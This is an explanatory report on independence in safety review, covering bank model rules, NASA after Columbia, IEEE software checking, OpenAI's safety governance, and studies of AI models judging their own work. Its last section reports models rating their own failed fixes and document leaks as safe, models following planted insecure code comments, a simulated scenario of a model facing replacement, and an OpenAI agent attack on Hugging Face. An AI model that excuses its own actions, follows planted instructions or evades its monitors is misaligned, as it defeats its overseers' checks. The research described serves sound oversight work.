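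Banks face less pressure to follow the new guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced it, states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply, and that the guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. They would probably have grounds to act after a loss like JPMorgan's, but they would find it harder to make a bank fix a weak review process before it had caused harm.

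The guidance covers traditional statistical models and some AI, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. The regulators described these systems as new and fast-changing, and left banks to choose suitable controls under their existing risk management. The OCC said the regulators would soon ask for public comment on how banks use these systems. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, and that the framework set no new expectations for banks.

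## NASA's safety staff and software checkers after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle programme at NASA, the US space agency, paid for much of the safety work meant to check it, whereas JPMorgan's model reviewers did not work for the traders whose model they approved. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit its left wing. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

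### How the programme bought its own safety review

NASA's headquarters set safety policy, but programme managers decided how to organise the work. The shuttle programme bought services from the safety offices at NASA's field centres, and its budget affected how much it could buy. The board that investigated the accident objected that programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them".

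Lines of authority also overlapped. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston ran the centre's shuttle safety division, served as the programme's safety manager and represented headquarters at important points in the safety process. He advised the shuttle programme's manager on safety and also led a review of safety concerns for headquarters before each launch, so he was reviewing his own work.

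Safety staff could not do their own detailed analyses either. They had to approve the engineers' work or argue against it in a meeting where, in the board's words, the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability".

Before the Columbia accident, NASA had received several warnings that its safety staff were not independent enough. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff still depended on programmes and field centres for money. In 1990 Congress's auditors found that the centres' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. The auditors recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. A 2002 task force suggested making an independent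 safety body's approval one of three needed for a launch, so that the body could stop any flight.

### What safety staff said during the flight

Engineers saw the foam strike on launch film the day after liftoff. NASA and its contractors formed a team to assess the damage, and the team wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Engineers requested pictures three times, but shuttle managers did not pursue the requests, so the team had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it.

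The team estimated the damage with Crater, a mathematical model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris Crater was designed for. Crater predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but the engineers believed that it overestimated the damage and judged that the foam would not have gone through the tiles. An experienced Boeing team in California had run Crater in the past, but Boeing had recently moved the work to Houston. This was the Houston team's first mission without guidance from the Californians, and nobody asked them for help. Three months earlier, the shuttle programme had predicted that the move would increase risk because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate.

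Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but said very little. One safety contractor asked the damage team's safety representative about the analysis. The representative said it was adequate, and the contractor did not pursue it further. A manager in the headquarters safety office raised the request for pictures with a safety official at Johnson and with the head of his own office. Neither acted, and the head of the office deferred to the shuttle managers.

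The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed this silence to a lack of "capability and resources independent of the Shuttle Program". That is probably only part of the explanation. The head of the headquarters safety office deferred to the shuttle programme even though he did not report to it. Engineers on the damage team also held back, and told investigators they had expected peers and managers to ridicule them if they pressed their concerns. A safety office with its own money might still have stayed quiet, but it could at least have commissioned its own analysis. The board tested how well the wing's front panels withstood foam strikes, and argued that safety experts in a healthier organisation would have had the authority to run such tests.

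It might have helped if someone had spoken up. A later NASA study found that a second shuttle, Atlantis, might have reached the crew in time to rescue them, before carbon dioxide built up in Columbia's cabin. NASA would have needed to confirm the damage within the first week and then prepare Atlantis without any serious problems.

### The proposal for an independent technical authority

The shuttle programme could also waive its own technical requirements. Its list of critical parts and hazards had 5,396 entries, of which 4,222 covered failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, which allowed the shuttle to fly without a redesign. It had left more than a third of these waivers unreviewed for ten years.

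The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended creating an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also run the hazard analyses, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

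The power to classify anomalies would have mattered a few months before the accident. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the fuel tank hit one of the shuttle Atlantis's booster rockets. The first recommendation was to record this as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had always done when that foam came off. The programme instead made it an ordinary action item due after the next launch, so the next shuttle flew before anyone had explained the problem. An authority with no stake in the schedule would have had less reason to put the problem off.

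The board took its model partly from the US Navy's submarine safety and nuclear reactor programmes, where the people who control technical requirements do not manage budgets or schedules. The reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that independently checks Air Force launches. Rockets that went through this process failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the board picked organisations with good records, and military and commercial launches differ in more than who checks them.

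### What NASA built and later changed

NASA first gave the new powers to individual experts, who received "warrants" from its chief engineer. Some warrants covered a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others covered an engineering discipline across the agency. Warrant holders set technical requirements and ruled on exceptions. They could not report to a programme manager, and they charged their work to a central fund. On questions of human safety they had the same authority as programme managers, and headquarters settled any dispute.

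NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center to provide independent testing, analysis and review. Reviewers need their own evidence to win an argument with a programme's engineers, and warrants alone would not have provided it.

An outside task group assessed these changes before the shuttle flew again in 2005. The group judged, in a summary published by SpaceRef, that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, and cited the technical authority. But seven of its 26 members added 20 pages of criticism. According to WRVO (2005), a public radio station, they wrote that "lessons that should have been learned have not been". They said NASA had again seemed to ignore a source of debris, this time ice on the fuel tank, until its new administrator, Michael Griffin, intervened. The technical authority was still new, but it is not encouraging that the head of the agency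 had to step in.

In 2006, Griffin replaced the warrants with a system in which engineering departments at NASA's field centres set the technical requirements for safe operation. These departments answered to the administrator through the centres' directors, while programme managers answered to him through a separate chain. Before a flight, the engineers certified that the requirements would keep it safe, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and safety staff certified that the manager had complied.

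This gave technical decisions to engineers who knew the work well, but it also brought the authority closer to the projects. In 2017 one office coordinated NASA's work on a new rocket, a crew capsule and ground systems. That October, Congress's audit office, GAO, found that two of the office's officials had engineering and safety jobs in the programme while also overseeing those areas as technical authorities. GAO warned that cost and schedule pressures could impair their independence, and compared the arrangement with the one before the Columbia accident.

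GAO recommended that NASA stop combining the engineering roles. As SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Warns NASA to Avoid Management Mistakes* reported, NASA partly agreed. It insisted that the double roles were well understood and had worked, but it planned to separate them as the programme moved from development into testing, by which time most of the important design decisions would have been made.

### Three kinds of independence in software checking

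NASA has also long used separate staff to check software. In 1993 it opened a facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, for independent verification and validation of its most critical software. Verification means checking that software meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Software can pass verification but fail validation if the requirements are wrong.

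The engineering association IEEE (2005) publishes a standard for this work, IEEE 1012. An annex to the 2004 edition defines technical, managerial and financial independence, though only as guidance. IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition, which also covers hardware and whole systems.

Under the 2004 definitions, technically independent checkers have not helped develop the software. They work out for themselves what problem it should solve and how, because people close to a solution tend to overlook subtle errors. They also use their own testing and analysis tools.

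Managerially independent checkers also set their own schedule. They send findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. This is a stronger protection than a right to report eventually, because a developer who sees a finding first can encourage the managers to dismiss it before they read it.

Financial independence stops a troubled project from using testing money to fix its own problems. A project at an AI lab can divert computing power in the same way, and some of OpenAI's safety staff have complained of getting too little of it.

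IEEE also rates five common arrangements by how much of each kind of independence they provide.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | An organisation chosen by the main contractor, which it reports to | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
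| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who did not work on the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, working beside the developers and mainly checking that they follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

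Regulations and contracts generally require the classical arrangement when a software failure could kill people. The shuttle carried a crew, but the position of NASA's shuttle safety staff, who reviewed much more than software, was closer to the internal arrangement.

### Testing the tools that both sides share

The standard lets developers and checkers share some tools. These include compilers, which turn code into a form a computer can run, and simulators that would cost too much to build twice. But the checkers must first test a shared tool to make sure it has no errors "that may mask errors in the software being analyzed and tested". They can skip this test for off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, for which verifying the input data is most important.

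An invented example shows how a shared tool can hide a fault. Suppose a spacecraft lands on the Moon using a radar altimeter, which measures its height ten times a second. Sometimes the altimeter loses the radar echo and reports a height of zero for up to three readings in a row. The landing software ignores a single zero, but after two in a row it registers a landing and turns off the engine. The spacecraft could still be hundreds of metres above the ground.

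Developers and checkers test the software on the same simulator. Its altimeter always reports the true height because whoever modeled it forgot about lost echoes. The developers run 1,000 simulated landings, and all of them succeed. The checkers are a separate team with their own manager and budget. They design another 1,000 landings, which also all succeed. Both teams report that the software works, but the second report adds almost no evidence about how the software handles lost echoes.

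The checkers can find the problem by planting a fault in a copy of the software. They delete the instruction that ignores a single zero. The altered copy should turn off the engine the first time the altimeter loses an echo, so some test landings should end in a crash. When all 1,000 succeed again, the checkers know their tests cannot detect this kind of fault.

They then find the mistake in the simulator and correct the altimeter model using recordings from the real instrument. The damaged copy now crashes, and the original software also crashes whenever it receives two zeros in a row. If that happens in 2% of landings, about 20 of the 1,000 simulated landings will fail.

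Checkers can do this without guessing which part of a simulator is wrong. They can disable each of the software's safety functions in turn and see whether any test fails. But this works only for functions that the developers wrote. If the developers had also forgotten about lost echoes, there would be no function to disable, and the checkers would have to compare the simulator with the real altimeter. A reviewer who uses a developer's AI model as a judge has a similar problem.

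Crater was also a shared tool, and no one had tested it for the way it was being used. The briefing slides on the foam noted that the debris was far larger than anything in Crater's test data, but only at the bottom of a page headed "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism". A safety office that routinely tested shared tools would have had good reason to reject the estimate before anyone debated whether Crater overestimated damage.

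### What separation costs

A second simulator can be expensive, and it might contain the same mistake as the first if both teams work from the same incomplete description of the altimeter. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared it to a $500 million enterprise. It did much more than check launches, but few organisations could afford to duplicate expertise on that scale. It is usually cheaper to share a tool and test it thoroughly, and to build separate tools only for faults that would be disastrous and hard to detect any other way.

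Checkers who are kept separate can also know too little about the work they check. IEEE acknowledges that internal checkers have access to staff who know the software, and that checkers who work alongside developers can report faults faster. The board found that NASA's safety staff depended too much on the shuttle programme for money, but also that its system safety specialists were cut off from mainstream engineering and had little influence on design. After NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor in 1996, experienced engineers changed jobs, and the agency came to rely on contractors to find and solve problems.

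The Navy's reactor programme preserves its knowledge by regularly rotating key headquarters staff through field posts, keeping its director for at least eight years, and recording the reason for every technical requirement. An engineer considering whether to waive a requirement can use those records to find out why it exists, without relying on the team that wants the waiver.

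## Computing power and deployment review at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

NASA's shuttle programme controlled much of the funding for its safety staff. Safety teams at an AI lab also depend on computing power, and OpenAI's leaders decide how much each team gets. In July 2023 they promised a large amount to a new research team called Superalignment. Ten months later they closed the team, amid complaints that they had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. Around the same time, OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what a separate safety board had approved for release.

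The Superalignment team did research and did not approve releases, so a shortage of computing power on that team does not by itself show that OpenAI reviewed its models less carefully.

### The 20% promise

Superalignment's task was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI announced that it would spend 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on the problem, spread over four years. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

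The words "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by then and used 1,000 over the next four years, the promised 20% would come to 20 units, or 2% of what it used.

OpenAI did not say when it would provide the computing power either. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn quoted a person familiar with the team who said nobody had ever explained the timing. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth.

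OpenAI also promised the computing power for work on the problem, not specifically for the Superalignment team. It called the team its main research bet but expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted the computing power those other teams used toward the promise.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the Superalignment team's work. They all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company reset the team's computing budget every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond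 to Kahn's requests for comment.

Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously because, they said, they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back shares from anyone who criticised it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about this clause, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its exit paperwork. The sources' reason for staying anonymous was understandable, but outsiders cannot check their account against the company's budgets.

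After resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote under his own name that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This is good evidence of a shortage, but in the passages Kahn quotes, Leike gives no figures and does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% promise.

Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Superalignment got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news site. Their figure fits what Kahn's sources said. On the loosest reading of the promise, OpenAI could have started at that level and provided the rest later, but it closed the team with more than three years of the promised period left.

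The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five told Kahn that it got worse after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman and then took him back after the staff revolted. Sutskever, a director, had voted to fire him and never returned to work at OpenAI. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. The sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win an argument over computing power. If they were right, the team was not financially independent, because its budget depended on one executive's standing.

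### The closure and OpenAI's response

Leike announced his resignation two days after Sutskever's departure. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved them into its wider research organisation. There is a reasonable case for this, since NASA's system safety specialists had little influence on the shuttle's design partly because they were cut off from its engineers. But researchers who join a larger group have to compete with its other projects, and they no longer have a leader who can argue only for them.

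Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted to rely more on testing models under development than on theoretical work about controlling future ones. Kahn's account of their reply includes nothing about the refused requests. Tech Brew reported that Altman later told The New Yorker he did not feel in tune with much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects.

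Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that other teams were doing part of Superalignment's work. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that about 200 people worked on safety at the company by then. Neither the testimony nor the headcount shows how much computing power the work now gets.

### Did the shortage weaken release reviews?

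OpenAI said it wanted Superalignment to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. It said this was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Some accounts instead treat Superalignment as part of the company's internal controls. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, described it as meant to be a check on the researchers who develop OpenAI's models.

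People outside the Superalignment team handled releases. ETV Bharat reported that, under a plan OpenAI published in December 2023, a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company would review safety reports, leaders would decide whether to release a model, and the directors could reverse the decision. When a manager refused Superalignment's request for processors, the team had to shrink or delay an experiment, but the tests for the next release could go ahead as planned. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. None of the sources he quotes described evaluators having to cut a release test short.

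The shortage of computing power may still have affected later reviews. Superalignment planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems and to automate the search for bad behaviour. It also planned to train misaligned models deliberately to test whether its methods would catch them. Reviewers need this research before they can trust a model to read transcripts for them. If the team did less of it in 2023, reviewers may have had weaker methods in 2026, though nobody can say how much weaker.

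The refusals also suggest how OpenAI's leaders weighed safety research against other uses of the same chips. Evaluators could reasonably worry about similar treatment, but the company needed their results before a launch, whereas managers can more easily put off long-term research because it has no launch date. Altman and Brockman's preference for testing current models might even have moved resources towards release reviews. To determine whether evaluators were treated similarly, an investigator would need to know how much computing power they asked for before each release, how much they got and which tests they dropped.

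### The safety board shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main backer, had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed AI systems before release. Critics say that people bypassed the safety board or misreported its decisions to OpenAI's directors. These disputes do not concern computing power, but they are more relevant to the quality of review than the Superalignment shortage is.

One dispute is about the safety review of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, but Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who relied on insiders, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

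Hagey also wrote that Altman failed to tell the directors about a GPT-4 test that Microsoft had run in India without the safety board's approval. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation, Microsoft ran the test in 2022 through its Bing search engine, and users did not know they were getting GPT-4. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but the same summary says nobody told OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Both claims could be true if OpenAI's staff gave the advice and Microsoft then ran the test without telling OpenAI's leaders, in which case Altman may have had nothing to report at first. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting.

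The best-supported account came from Murati, who testified under oath in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The court saw her recorded deposition in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. TechYes reported that she answered "No" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, and his account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory, she then made sure the safety board reviewed the model.

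The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo asked an expert witness to assume this was true. If he and Murati were describing the same model, her testimony contradicts his claim that no review took place. The review happened because Murati, a senior executive, checked what Altman had told her. She described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

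The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati about the safety review.

In at least one of these disputes, the directors had relied on Altman to tell them what the reviewers had decided. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was used to the directors "not being very informed", and she came to believe that Altman was not motivated to help them oversee the company, according to Lopatto. An independent investigation into the allegations behind Altman's firing produced no written report, Tech Brew noted, whereas Enron's directors published their inquiry, although it was flawed.

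The December 2023 plan dealt with part of this problem. The Safety Advisory Group had to send its reports "concurrently" to OpenAI's leaders and directors, much as IEEE's independent software checkers send their findings to developers and managers at the same time. A chief executive would find it harder to claim three approvals if the directors could read the reviewers' own report, but the rule would not help if nobody sent a model for review.

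### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's resignation, OpenAI's directors set up a Safety and Security Committee. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it with two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and with Altman. The committee was to make recommendations to the full board, with the first due in 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). Altman therefore helped review decisions that he and his managers had made. Fortune (2024) pointed out that his role could attract scrutiny, given Leike's criticism of how the company treated safety.

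Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June 2024. Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, joined later that summer. In September, OpenAI turned the committee into an "independent Board oversight committee" with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. The board committee then "provides oversight of these decisions". Directors could in principle delay a launch that the chief executive wanted, but they still depended on his staff for the tests and analysis.

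### The terms agreed with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead after OpenAI agreed to conditions, several of which protect safety review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of AI policy advocates who criticised the restructuring, examined the information about OpenAI's compliance that was public by September 2026.

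| Condition | What was public by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The rule is in the company's charter, but there is little evidence of how directors apply it |
| The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security | OpenAI has not published the contract or said which actions it covers |
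| The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release | Its chair has testified that it formally requested two delays |
| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings | Kolter holds this position |
| The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | OpenAI has not published the agreement, and the committee has no known staff of its own |

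These conditions strengthened the committee's position on paper. Before the restructuring, OpenAI's own board had created the committee and set its powers. Now the company would risk a dispute with two state governments if it ignored the committee. The attorneys general also meet regularly with OpenAI's leaders and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

The condition on resources leaves the overseers dependent on the company they oversee. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company also funds its own audit committee, but the committee decides how much money is appropriate. OpenAI's agreement provides for what is "reasonably required", and it is unclear who decides what that means. All the members of OpenAI's committee are part-time directors. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If the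 committee has no analysts, it will struggle to dispute a risk assessment written by the company's staff, as NASA's safety officials struggled to dispute those of the shuttle engineers.

Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. They should follow the mission on safety matters in both roles, but they also have to think about the company's revenue. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain warned that this might create conflicts of interest.

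### Who holds these powers now, and how they have used them

Kolter still chaired the committee in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded a nonprofit research centre and then advised the US government on testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer at the company, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. His appointment to the nonprofit's board therefore appears to meet another condition set by the attorneys general, who gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

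Christiano knows the technical work and does not seem inclined to reassure people. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His own rough estimate of that risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

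The main public evidence about the committee is Kolter's sworn testimony from May 2026. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is better evidence than a written power that nobody has used. But in his published remarks, Kolter does not identify the models or explain what worried the committee, how long the delays lasted or what changed before release. He described requests for delays, so his remarks do not show what would happen if OpenAI's leaders refused one. The lack of pushback could mean that the leaders respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept.

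OpenAI has also slowed its own work with no public sign that the committee ordered it. In August 2026 the company paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI had said the committee would oversee its investigation of a July attack by its agents on another company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish, however, whether the committee had heard about the security failures that led up to the attack.

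The committee also relies on staff whose teams the company can reorganise. In May, Kolter listed the Preparedness team, which worked on the company's framework for dangerous capabilities, among OpenAI's safety groups. In August, OpenAI dissolved that team and moved its work to other groups, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026). Unlike Superalignment, Preparedness tested OpenAI's own models, including to see whether they could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Closing it could therefore directly affect release reviews, unless the groups that took over the tests have enough people, time and computing power to run them.

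## Experiments on AI models that judge their own work

A review team with enough people, time and computing power still has to decide how far to trust the AI models that read for it. A model may rate its own work too generously. It may also make the same mistakes as the model whose work it checks, even if different companies built the two models. Researchers have measured both problems, mostly on short tasks with known answers.

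### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied models that rate actions they have just taken. The researchers came from Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. They found that models often rated an action as safer or more correct when the layout of the conversation made it look like their own, an effect they call self-attribution bias. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, all older than the models the labs now use.

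For the baseline, the researchers put a piece of code or a proposed action into a user's message in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it, usually out of 10. They compared this with two other arrangements. In one, the model wrote the code and rated it in the same reply. In the other, the code appeared in the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. The code stayed the same, so any difference in ratings had to come from how the researchers presented it.

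Two of the main tasks involved programming. In the first, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated whether the fixes were correct. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, and used automated tests to check which fixes worked. In the second, they planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that asked for something insecure. They kept the cases where the model followed the comments, then asked it to rate the security risk or decide whether to approve the change.

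The other tasks involved using a computer. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, and asked models to rate the risk of an action in each. They also used an existing set of simulations in which a model handles a company's email, faces replacement and can leak confidential documents.

When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, it rated a working fix above a failed one about 99% of the time (a measure called AUROC). This fell to 92% when the fix was in its previous reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The drop happened mainly because GPT-5 rated failed fixes higher than it did in a new conversation, and those are the fixes a reviewer most needs to find.

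In one of the tests on insecure code, the bias made approval five times as likely. Some ratings also reversed. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model who had written the code made little difference to its ratings. The averages typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

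### Why ordinary tests can miss the bias

Developers often test a monitoring model on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues usually found a much weaker bias, or none, on such examples. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes as if it had written them itself, it ranked them correctly 99% of the time. A developer who saw only that result would expect the monitor to work far better than GPT-5 did when rating its own fixes.

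That comparison changes the rater as well as the author, so part of the gap might come from differences between the two models. But the researchers also had many models rate one another's code, and the largest increases appeared mainly when a model rated its own.

There were exceptions. In the phishing scenarios, models underrated the risk of actions they had not taken. In a test using other authors' essays on ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models judged the essays more harshly when the conversation presented them as the model's own.

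These results complicate testing a model with planted faults. The model might flag nearly all the faults that people wrote but still be lenient towards its own. The reviewer also needs examples of the model's own failures, and a way to identify them that doesn't depend on the model, such as running the code.

Reviewers can largely avoid self-attribution bias by moving the work into a new conversation. The researchers advise against asking the agent about its actions at the end of the same session, even though this takes less computation because the model has already processed the transcript. However, they used simple tasks and could not say how strong the bias would be in a long agent session.

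A new conversation may not help much with other kinds of error. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had a Claude model look for 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, and reviews in the session that had produced the work scored 27.1%. The difference was not significant. The errors came from separate sessions, so the model was not judging mistakes it had made earlier in the conversation, which may be why the new session made so little difference.

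### Self-preference in AI judges

Self-preference is a related bias in which a judge comparing answers from several models favours its own. By 2024, researchers had reported it in GPT-4 and linked it to the model's ability to recognise its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many early measurements were flawed, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right.

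*Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments, which stand in for the answers' real quality. *UDA* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with other judges' scores for them. On one benchmark, the bias ranged from -38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers and others greatly overrated them. A lab therefore has to measure the bias in the model it uses as a judge.

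It is unclear whether hiding the author's name would reduce bias. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote the code made little difference, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can bias judges in both directions.

### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Even a judge with no bias towards its own work can miss the same faults as the developer. Suppose a system has 1,000 faults, and the developer's check and the judge each miss 100 of them. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the developer's, about 10 faults (1%) will pass both checks. If the judge has many of the same blind spots, 60 faults (6%) might pass both.

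| Reviewer (illustrative figures) | Misses among the 900 faults the developer caught | Misses among the 100 faults the developer missed | Reviewer's overall miss rate | Faults that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses unrelated to the developer's | 90 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Shared blind spot | 40 | 60 | 10% | 6% |
| Weaker, but misses unrelated to the developer's | 270 | 30 | 30% | 3% |

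A test on all 1,000 faults would give the first two reviewers the same score, although one lets through six times as many faults as the other. The weaker reviewer in the last row would score much lower than both, but would still be a better second check than the reviewer with the shared blind spot.

To measure a shared blind spot, a lab has to test the reviewer on faults that the lab's existing checks missed, and it often learns about those only after something has gone wrong. Anthropic did roughly this with the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and found that its automated code reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of them.

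### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

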